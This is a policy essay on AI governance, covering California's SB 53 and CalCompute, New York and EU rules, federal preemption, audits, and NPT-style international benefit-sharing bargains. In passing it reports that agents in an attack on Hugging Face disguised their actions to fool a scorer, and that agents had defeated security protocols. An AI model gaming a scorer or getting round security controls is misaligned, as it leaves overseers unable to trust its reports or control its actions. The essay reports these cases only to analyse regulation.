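**Safety frameworks.** Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for dangerous abilities, respond to them and protect model weights. The state doesn't set the standard, so a company that writes a weak framework and follows it complies. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.002% for one that earns $50 billion. This provision serves the goal of preventing catastrophe. The Chamber of Progress disliked it most, along with the reports that developers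 must publish with each new model. Those reports must list the languages a model supports, which is somewhat useful to people who don't speak English.

**Incident reports.** Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The definition is narrow and may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The attack would most likely qualify only if the agents had used deception to get around OpenAI's controls or monitoring in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. Some agents did disguise their actions, but they did so to fool a scorer.

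Members of the public can report incidents too, but the office has to review only developers' reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. People who want evidence for a lawsuit will therefore get little from this system.

**Whistleblowers.** A developer may not punish certain employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This strong protection covers only the few employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who discovers that a hiring product screens out older women would have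 to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

### CalCompute without a budget

CalCompute is the provision that most directly serves fair distribution. The statute calls for a computing cluster, within the University of California if possible, that enables "equitable innovation by expanding access to computational resources". A fourteen-member consortium was to plan it, with three seats for labour organisations and three for ethicists, consumer advocates and other public-interest groups. None of the Chamber of Progress's objections printed in the Senate analysis mentions CalCompute.

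The Senate had passed an earlier version of the bill 37–0 in May 2025, before the Assembly added the requirements for frameworks and incident reports. The final version passed 29–8 in the Senate and 45–7 in the Assembly, according to Fisher Phillips' *California lawmakers pass landmark AI transparency law for frontier models*. None of these votes committed money to the CalCompute cluster, because that section would take effect only if legislators later funded it.

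StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026) reports that the initiative was missing from the state budget after the May review. The state had estimated that planning it would cost $2.5 million. Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) shows that the governor proposed about $2.8 million for one year of work on the safety provisions, with two posts at the Office of Emergency Services and eight at the Department of Justice.

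The state could not appoint the fourteen members without an appropriation, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition's website. An independent group that had been working with the Government Operations Agency formed its own consortium with the agency's approval. It includes researchers from seven California universities and plans to report by 1 January 2027. *CalCompute framework report research funding*, a Manifund appeal, asked donors to pay for the research. The plan may turn out just as well, but legislative leaders no longer choose the members, so unions and consumer advocates have lost their guaranteed seats.

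In June 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom announced a contract that gives state agencies Anthropic's Claude at half price. The contract may be a good deal, but it gives the public no say in how Anthropic runs Claude.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53, and part of the way back

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047, an earlier bill that its author, Senator Scott Wiener, got through the legislature in 2024. SB 1047 would have required safety protocols before training, a way to shut models down, and third-party audits. It would also have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee these rules. Like SB 53, it included a plan for a public computing cluster. Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended "trust but verify", under which companies choose their own precautions but must disclose them,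 and government bodies check what they say.

An Assembly committee tried to add yearly third-party audits of developers to California's SB 53. According to Assembly staff, the audits would have started in 2030 to give the small auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law requires large developers only to describe how they use outside assessors.

In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on who may check AI, and State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) followed the same month. The order cited apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI and agents that had defeated security protocols. The resulting recommendations, which are not yet law, came out in November. According to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they include state safety standards, mandatory independent testing, and powers to order an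 emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI in designing its own successors. Newsom now supports several ideas from the bill he vetoed. One of the four expert advisers, Alondra Nelson, had argued in 2023 for a definition of AI safety that includes rights and justice.

### New York and the European Union

*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, credits California's SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the text close to SB 53, then signed it in December 2025.

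New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It has no equivalent of California's whistleblower section and no plan for public compute. But the state was already giving researchers access to compute through a separate programme, Empire AI, a public research cluster with more than $400 million from the state, universities and donors. The governor promoted it as economic development.

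The EU's AI Act is broader than either state law. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. SB 53 doesn't require disclosure of training data, which Gebru and colleagues had asked for in 2023. Providers of the most powerful models, which the Act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights.

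In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply. The code names four systemic risks that providers of these models must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

They are nearly the same as the four in DeepSeek's policy. Fundamental rights appear in a broader list that a provider must consider when it looks for other systemic risks. A provider must therefore always assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon, but it has to assess discrimination in the same depth only if its own search identifies discrimination as a systemic risk.

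The first draft of the code, from November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. When a later draft moved it to the optional part, the Centre for Democracy and Technology's European office objected that this left many rights without proper protection. Reporters Without Borders left the drafting process because the text did so little for people's right to reliable information. One defence of the final version is that other parts of the AI Act deal with discrimination where a system is used, for example in hiring. Relying on those parts is sensible for a hiring tool, but it does less about a bias in one model that thousands of products inherit.

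Companies could also sign individual chapters of the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright.

### Stopping Washington from overriding the states

The two sides have cooperated most broadly in opposing the ten-year block on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. A letter to Congress against it had 141 signatories, including the Alphabet Workers Union, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, the Economic Policy Institute, the Southern Poverty Law Center and Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology. Forty state attorneys general from both parties sent their own letter. Encode and the Future of Life Institute also campaigned against the block before the Senate rejected it. The two sides could easily oppose it together because it threatened laws that each supported,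 and they didn't have to agree on what should replace those laws.

The Trump administration then tried to act without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting parts of state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state AI laws.

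Colorado's 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. After xAI and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The new law is based on notices to consumers and, according to EPIC, removes "many important safety and testing requirements". Equity-first groups have therefore already lost one of their most important state laws to the threat of pre-emption, while SB 53 remains in force.

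The two sides have found it harder to oppose proposals in Congress on the same grounds. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years in exchange for twice-yearly audits of leading developers. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) lists labour unions and consumer advocates among the critics. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". The two sides opposed the draft for different reasons, an incompletely theorized agreement of the kind Stix and Maas describe. Sponsors could have divided them by offering the safety group tougher audits while keeping the freeze.

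The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, is narrower. It would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and apply their general laws. As introduced, the bill would spare many of the state laws that equity-first groups care about but block much of what California proposed in November. The coalition that stayed united against a broader ten-year block might therefore split over this bill.

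On 19 November, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state laws but not stricter ones. That would suit both sides, although someone would have to decide which laws are stricter. As of early December 2026, Congress has not overridden state AI laws, and no court has accepted the administration's arguments for overriding them. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the leading bill is being rewritten to protect stronger state rules.

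SB 53 contains a modest version of the same idea. California may let developers satisfy its incident rules by following a federal rule that is at least as strict.

### The same words for different demands

The Secure AI Project defended SB 53 in a letter written with technology equity groups. The AI Now Institute has published recommendations over several years, and the two organisations use much of the same vocabulary.

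| Subject | Secure AI Project's letter on SB 53 | AI Now Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Large developers publish their safety plans and test results for the most severe risks | Companies prove that a system works and does no harm |
| Independent audit | Developers publish the results of outside tests for catastrophic risk | Simple bans are better, because audits often strengthen the leading companies |
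| Liability | Nothing new for people whom a model harms | Companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for staff who report catastrophic risks or breaches of SB 53 | Protection for staff who report or refuse unethical work, or organise colleagues |
| Incidents | Developers must report a tightly defined set, and the public may report | Regulators pursue harm to workers and consumers under existing law |

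The two sides agree most about protecting whistleblowers. A law that protects anyone at an AI company who reports a serious danger or a serious breach of civil rights law could satisfy both, and it would cost the state very little. Liability divides them most. A fine paid to the state may deter a careless developer, but it doesn't compensate a worker who was fired because of a faulty system.

"Audit" is the term most likely to mislead, because it can refer to two different tests, and a model can pass either one and fail the other. In New York City, employers that use automated hiring tools need a yearly *bias audit*, which compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If the tool advances 40% of white applicants and 28% of Black applicants, the employer has to publish the ratio of 0.70. An auditor of a frontier model might instead remove the model's filters and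 test whether it can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

California's two new laws on checking AI reflect this split. SB 813 sets up a system for certifying organisations that assess AI for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors who assess whether AI complies with state law, including laws against discrimination. A politician who promises "independent audits" could mean either kind of assessment, so supporters should ask which before endorsing the promise.

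Both kinds of auditor need independence from the companies they check. According to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026), the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 worth of AI processing, run on credits that OpenAI paid for. An auditor who depends on such support has a reason to stay on good terms with the company that provides it.

### Why disclosure passes and access stalls

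A disclosure rule costs the state little, since companies write the reports and a handful of officials read them. It also lets supporters postpone their disagreements over what to do with the information. A union and an existential risk group can both want to know what OpenAI's tests found, even if the union would use the results to bargain over working conditions and the risk group would use them to argue for a pause.

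Providing access to a public computing cluster requires early decisions about who gets to use it, such as whether the next thousand hours go to a cancer laboratory, a start-up or a safety tester. Some writers who put catastrophic risk first also worry about who else might use the cluster. Disclosure rules have losers too, but they are a few large companies, and California's legislators passed such rules over their objections.

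The yearly cost of a computing cluster is probably a bigger obstacle than opposition in principle. No prominent opponent of SB 53 campaigned against CalCompute, yet it still got no money. New York funded Empire AI without tying it to a safety law. Accountability measures also stall when they become expensive or threaten a company's right to release its product, as happened with mandatory audits and New York's ban on unreasonably risky models.

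California's November report proposes funding CalCompute without relying on the budget, through a surcharge on the fees developers owe to independent verifiers. CalCompute would give outside researchers the compute to test advanced models. If developers paid verifiers $100 million a year and the surcharge was 10%, the resulting $10 million would buy about 320 H100 chips at the price used earlier, before electricity and staff. That would help independent testers substantially, but it would be little to share among California's universities, non-profits and small firms. Daniel Romo, who directs the independent consortium, supports the proposal but told StateScoop that safety oversight is "such a small aspect" of what communities need. If a surcharge on safety testing funds the cluster, safety testers will have a strong claim to use it first.

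## International bargains that trade safety duties for access

California can make AI developers pay towards a public computing cluster because they do business there. Kenya's parliament has much less power over the same companies, so countries like Kenya have to bargain for access. Several writers propose that governments accept limits or inspections on dangerous AI systems in exchange for their people getting useful systems, the means to build their own, or money. The second half of that exchange is usually called *benefit-sharing*, the deliberate transfer of AI resources, access or income to countries that would otherwise go without.

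Such a deal would serve both goals if it worked. Poorer countries would get technology they can't otherwise afford, and reckless developers would have fewer places to escape the rules. Most of the designs borrow from the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), whose record is mixed.

### Article IV and its record

The NPT lets five states keep nuclear weapons. All other members promise never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. In return, the nuclear powers promise to negotiate towards disarmament, and Article IV provides for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

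Article IV, as printed in UNODA's *Text of the Treaty*, affirms every member's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Members also undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information", and those able to do so must help others develop peaceful uses, with regard for the needs of poorer regions. Arms Control Association's *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* points out that this creates obligations as well as rights. But the article sets no amount or deadline and names no payer, so it is very hard to show that anyone has broken it.

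Some sharing did happen, and the IAEA still trains nuclear specialists in member states. But in 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the main suppliers then agreed on common export limits. Several developing countries thought these limits broke the promise in Article IV. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, records that at the treaty's 1995 review conference Iran insisted on changes to the committees' terms of reference, partly so that it could bring up export controls in several contexts. Suppliers also had reasons for caution, since Iran was later found to have been building enrichment facilities in secret.

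India has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted it from its export restrictions. This gave India much of what members were supposed to get for joining. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) says many people in the Global South think the nuclear powers gave less than they promised.

The latest review conference ended in May 2026 without an agreement, the third in a row to do so. This failure is only weak evidence for the complaint about Article IV, because Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) lists the conflict in the Middle East and Iran's nuclear programme among the main disputes. Members still expressed general support for the treaty, including its promise of peaceful technology.

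The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has done better at limiting the spread of nuclear weapons than at providing access to peaceful nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than many governments feared in the 1960s. The promise of access in Article IV probably deserves little credit for this, since many countries joined because their neighbours were also giving up the bomb or because the United States protected them. A safety agreement can therefore survive a disappointing deal on access if its members value safety for its own sake.

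A supplier can sell a country reactor fuel without selling it an enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs. The nearest equivalent in AI is structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights. This leaves recipients more vulnerable to a cutoff than buyers of reactor fuel, because a developer can end access to a model in seconds, while a reactor can run for a year or more on fuel already delivered.

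### A narrow core with access attached

Daniel Stauffacher of the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva based his plan on bank regulation. After the financial crisis of 2008, governments agreed on extra standards for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, and left most other banking rules to each country. Stauffacher wants AI rules to have three similar layers:

- **A binding core** would cover loss of control and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. It would apply only to models trained with more than roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP that also show abilities well beyond earlier models.
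- **Voluntary technical cooperation** would include shared testing methods, common formats for incident reports, and recognition of one another's safety assessments.
- **National discretion** would cover everything else, including content rules, data policy and industrial strategy.

The core's threshold is ten to a hundred times the threshold for the EU's strictest duties, so a university in Lagos could adapt or train models while staying well below it. The UN's scientific panel would review the threshold regularly as algorithms improve.

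Stauffacher thinks most countries will reject binding rules if those who already have the technology seem to be "pulling up the ladder behind them". Negotiations over those rules would therefore also have to produce commitments on access. Rich countries and development banks would help others adapt open models, build regional computing centres, and pay for open models as public goods. His example is Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers published its training data and methods as well as its weights. He also wants packages that combine electricity, internet connections, compute and training.

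This plan would burden poorer countries much less than the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, which would restrict training runs a hundred times smaller. But this plan relies on open models to provide access, while imposing safety duties on both open and closed models. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones. If some open models fall within the core, their developers may have to withhold the weights, and recipients would lose the best models available to them. The plan would then also have to offer controlled access.

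The plan also differs from the NPT in who gives something up. Under the NPT, the nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the countries due to receive technology accepted the tightest limits. Under Stauffacher's plan, the United States and China would accept most of the new duties and presumably supply much of the technology too. Kenya would give up almost nothing for now, because nobody there trains models above the threshold. It could offer its consent and promises about the future, such as registering large computing clusters, stopping chip smugglers and refusing to host developers fleeing the rules.

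### Safety as a condition of sharing

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, starts from sharing rather than from a treaty on extreme risks. It defines benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities.

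Here safety is a condition on what countries share, whereas Stauffacher treats it as part of an exchange. For example, a health ministry might get a diagnostic model whose developers had left out expert virology, and agree to keep it on secure computers. Governments could start on this without a global treaty. But non-proliferation doesn't make companies that already have dangerous capabilities more careful, so people who put preventing catastrophe first would want more.

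*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) presents more specific proposals from a September 2025 workshop at Oxford, intended for the upcoming summit in New Delhi. One is a patent pool, in which owners license their inventions together on easier terms, as some drug companies have done for medicines in poor countries. Another is a review, led by researchers from the Global Majority, of AI's benefits and harms there after release. The review would serve both goals at fairly low cost, since donors could use it to choose what to share and developers could learn from it about dangers that tests in California miss.

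*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more centralised design, in which the United States and its allies would build frontier models in a joint public-private project. People in participating countries could use a model on the project's servers, or the project could give a copy to a licensed organisation in each country, which would adapt it and serve local users. An international agency could oversee the transfers. Local copies would make participating countries less dependent on the project, but they could leak. A footnote says that rich countries have a selfish reason to include the Global South, because misuse of AI there could threaten them just as a biosafety failure could.

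### Resources, access or income

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, Centre for the Governance of AI, 2025) is the most careful comparison of what countries could share. It distinguishes the resources used to build AI, access to finished systems, and income from AI. The table separates open weights from other kinds of access because no one can withdraw them once they are released.

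| What countries share | What recipients gain | New risk | Who pays | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, data, training and know-how | The ability to build or adapt AI themselves | Someone builds a dangerous model, or more developers join the race | Governments, development banks, cloud and chip companies | Rented compute, yes; chips the recipient owns, with difficulty; skills, no |
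| Use of a model on its developer's servers | Capable AI without the cost of developing it | Misuse, which the developer can watch for, and dependence | The developer, through lower prices, or a government, through subsidies | Yes, at once |
| Open weights | A model they can keep and change | Misuse that the developer can't stop | The developer or a public funder | No |
| Income | Money for whatever they need most | Little added danger from AI, but possible corruption or political interference | Shareholders or taxpayers | Future payments, yes, unless recipients own the shares |

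Resources increase a country's independence the most, but each resource depends on the others. A country with chips but no engineers gains little, and engineers can leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022.

Access to AI models hosted on a developer's servers is the quickest kind to provide, but cost is still an obstacle. In 2025, a $20-a-month ChatGPT subscription would have cost the average person in a low-income country at least a fifth of their income. Developers could charge less in poorer countries, as Netflix does, but some users in rich countries would pretend to live there. People without reliable internet access would gain little from lower prices.

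Sharing can also affect whether countries race to build dangerous systems. Suppose that winning such a race is worth 100 to a country, entering costs 15, and its chance of winning is 10%. It would lose 5 on average by entering, so it stays out. If a leading country then shares technology that raises the chance to 25%, the country would gain 10 on average by entering, so it joins the race. A credible promise to pay it 20 for staying out would make staying out the better choice.

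Income therefore looks like the safest thing to share, but it gives recipients no say in AI development. A country could receive large payments every year and still depend entirely on foreign models. The moderator of an event during the Geneva dialogue warned that even "access without agency is dependence", according to the Global Network Initiative.

### The windfall clause and public wealth funds

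Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the *windfall clause* in 2019. Under it, an AI company commits in advance to donating part of its profits above a very high threshold, such as a set share of world economic output. Companies might agree because the promise costs nothing unless their profits pass that threshold, and it is good publicity in the meantime.

If a windfall clause required a company to give away 10% of any profit above 1% of world output, or about $1.2 trillion, a company with a profit of $1.5 trillion would owe $30 billion. That is about $43 for each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty, a useful but modest sum. No company has ever made an annual profit close to $1.2 trillion. A windfall clause therefore can't pay for the compute and training that countries want now, and it would be a poor reward for accepting inspections today.

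Companies can also go back on a promise once it becomes expensive. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit. By early 2025, Dennis and colleagues noted reports that it planned to drop this arrangement to attract investors. The OpenAI Foundation now holds a large stake in the company instead of the promised returns above the cap, and poorer countries had no formal say in the change. A legally binding clause would be safer, though directors who owe a duty to shareholders may refuse to sign one.

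A public wealth fund does not rely on a company's generosity. In one version, the *AI Growth Bond*, a public body buys shares in AI companies and pays out the dividends. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a group of governments could do this internationally. If a $3 billion fund's shares rose tenfold while AI replaced large numbers of workers, the fund would have $30 billion to help them. If AI disappointed investors, the fund would shrink, but fewer people would need its help.

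Early ownership also changes who has power, because shareholders don't have to ask for a new payment every year. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* calls this approach "predistribution", which means giving people income-producing assets or skills before inequality grows instead of compensating them afterwards. But governments that own AI shares lose money when a safety rule delays a profitable model, which could make them worse regulators. They would also put more capital into an industry that some people who fear catastrophe want to slow down. Taxing AI profits would avoid the first problem, but voters would have to agree to send the money abroad. In 2023, only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

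*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes AI development funds run through the UN, the World Bank and regional development banks, citing the Global Environment Facility as a precedent. Existing banks could start lending sooner than a new institution could. But countries would have to repay the loans, so the loans would be a weak reward for accepting safety duties unless the terms were very generous.

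### What governments agreed in New Delhi

The declaration from the New Delhi summit is the broadest statement on access so far. The official text from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. The United States, China, Russia and Iran endorsed it.

They could do so because the declaration, which uses the word "voluntary" ten times, commits them to very little. Under "Democratizing AI Resources", the endorsers recognise the importance of affordable access and "take note" of a voluntary, non-binding Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI. Under "Secure and Trusted AI", they recognise the importance of security and industry's voluntary measures, as well as a Trusted AI Commons, also voluntary and non-binding, that will collect testing tools and good practice.

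The text doesn't link access to safety. Countries can benefit from the charter without accepting inspections, and they don't have to share anything in return for others making their AI safer. The declaration doesn't mention frontier models or catastrophic risk. The Oxford group had asked for a clause committing signatories to open-weight models, representative datasets and responsible licensing, but the endorsers only noted that open-source applications can help AI spread "where appropriate".

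The Trusted AI Commons could still be somewhat useful to both sides. A regulator in Ghana could download tests that it can't afford to develop. But the declaration does not say who will pay to keep the tests up to date, and developers have no duty to run them on their models.

### What came out of Geneva

Before the UN's Global Dialogue in July, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a roadmap with a framework for evaluating frontier models in one annex and one for access to AI infrastructure in another. Governments negotiating both annexes at once could have made concessions on one in return for gains on the other.

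The Dialogue produced a summary by its co-chairs instead. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills decide which countries benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
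- Human rights, and children's protection in particular, matter at every stage of AI's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The first point at least mentions risk, and the second is about distribution. None of them limits dangerous systems or links access to safety duties.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways of checking risks. He also asked governments to support a $3 billion Global Fund for AI and a network of training centres, for which more than 20 states had nominated institutions. He compared public spending on AI capacity in developing countries to a "rounding error" beside private investment in AI infrastructure, which approached half a trillion dollars last year. The fund would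 equal about 0.6% of that investment. But he presented safety and capacity as separate priorities and did not suggest exchanging one for the other.

The consultations before the meeting show why a trade might appeal, since parties that want different things can each give up what they value less. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers received over 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first. However, most of the groups that wanted safety were not states, so they couldn't offer chips or sign a treaty. The United States, which had the most to offer, took part only at the working level, and its representative talked about adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue's mandate covers just one more session.

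Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a "Dialogue of Dialogues" as more promising. It would connect existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. It can't bind the United States or China, but it could help countries recognise one another's safety tests. Suppose a Kenyan company wants to sell a medical system in three markets, each of which requires its own $50,000 evaluation. If all three accept the same evaluation, the company saves $100,000, and patients are just as well protected as long as the shared test is as strict as the old ones. The safety measure then improves access directly, so nobody has to be paid to accept it.

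### Dependence

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, warn that sharing AI's benefits can reinforce the inequality it is meant to reduce. They cite global health, where countries that provide genetic resources for research usually don't receive the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products. They also cite space, where developing countries remain far behind despite the UN's call for exploration to benefit everyone. Both cases are good reasons to be cautious about promises of sharing, though neither shows what would have happened without those promises.

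A country would depend more deeply on donated AI than on a one-off delivery of medicine. If it moves its clinics and tax offices onto a donated model, the donor can later raise the price, demand the country's vote at the UN or withdraw the service. A donor might also require recipients to use its cloud or forbid them to build competing models. Even a willing donor may be unable to keep its promise. US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and a foreign clinic that relied on them could have done nothing about it.

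War can have the same effect. Stauffacher reports that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June disrupted banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. Regional computing centres in the same place would not have helped, so countries also need copies elsewhere and some systems that can run locally.

A bargain could limit these dangers by giving recipients open models for essential services and offering the most dangerous abilities only through servers. Donors could also pay several years of funding into an independent account at the start. A year's notice before donors end server access, except in an emergency, would give hospitals time to switch.

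Penalties are a harder problem. If a government lets someone train a prohibited model, cutting off its clinics' diagnostic system would hurt patients without making anyone safer. Suspending the country's access to large amounts of compute would make more sense. If a rich country breaks its promise to share, the recipient's main response is to stop keeping its own safety promises. This is a weak threat if the recipient has no frontier developers. If it does have them, carrying out the threat would endanger everyone, including the recipient.

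### Rival coalitions

Conditions on access can serve a donor's foreign policy as easily as safety. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes O'Keefe's proposal for "Chips for Peace", in which a coalition, probably led by the United States, would regulate AI at home and stop harmful capabilities from spreading. Members would receive benefits to compensate for the burden of regulation. That is a real safety bargain, but the article also discusses sharing benefits to secure the American lead in AI. A government offered cheap compute may find it hard to tell whether the offer is meant to improve safety or secure that lead.

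Two rival groups already exist. The American-led Pax Silica had 24 signatories by the end of June, and 29 countries have signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that the US State Department plans to spend between $1 million and $50 million on each of three Pax Silica agreements. The agreements would support a system that verifies the origin of chips and minerals and speeds up their shipment, starting with Panama's ports. This arrangement resembles an access-for-security bargain, since partners help track sensitive goods and get faster trade, but its stated purpose is to secure supply chains, not to prevent engineered pandemics or loss of control.

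Competition between the two groups may get poorer countries better offers. It could also weaken safety, because a country that dislikes one group's inspections can turn to the other. A common set of minimum duties for members of both groups would prevent that, and the United States and China would have to agree on only a short list. Stauffacher's core is probably narrow enough to serve as that list. The groups could still offer different benefits.

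### Who has something to trade

The most serious doubt is whether countries with advanced AI need to bargain with countries that lack it. The United States would value China's restraint more than any other concession, and it can negotiate for that without offering anything to countries such as Kenya. Stauffacher claims that no binding regime will emerge unless it credibly addresses access, but the United States and China might create one between themselves without doing so.

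A two-country agreement would probably soon involve others. Inspectors would need access to data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand, where Chinese companies have trained models, and help from chip suppliers such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These countries could ask for something in return for helping to enforce limits, and so could any other country that attracts large data centres.

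India has a different kind of leverage. In April 2025, Wiaterek and Snoeij pointed out that India was the largest open market for technology giants and OpenAI's second-largest market, and would host the next summit. They wondered whether India could demand better terms for the Global Majority. The summit produced only voluntary commitments on access. India may do better by negotiating with individual companies, but those deals would mainly help India.

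The countries with the most to trade are therefore not the ones that most need help. Malawi, for example, has a small market and few data centres to inspect. It might gain from negotiating as part of a regional group, though a larger neighbour could take most of what the group wins. The Southern coalitions that published their demands in July avoid this problem by treating support as a duty of rich countries. That is a better moral argument for including Malawi than its bargaining power, but it gives self-interested governments no new reason to pay.

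Some kinds of sharing need no bargain because they also protect the giver. The United States warns other governments, including China, about possible satellite collisions because the debris would threaten its own satellites. For the same reason, rich countries could give poorer ones AI tools that find flaws in hospital software or detect new diseases, and pay for the staff to use them. An outbreak that doctors in Malawi catch early is less likely to reach Boston. This reasoning applies to defensive tools and public health, but a donor would need another motive to give compute to a Malawian company that wants to compete with American ones.
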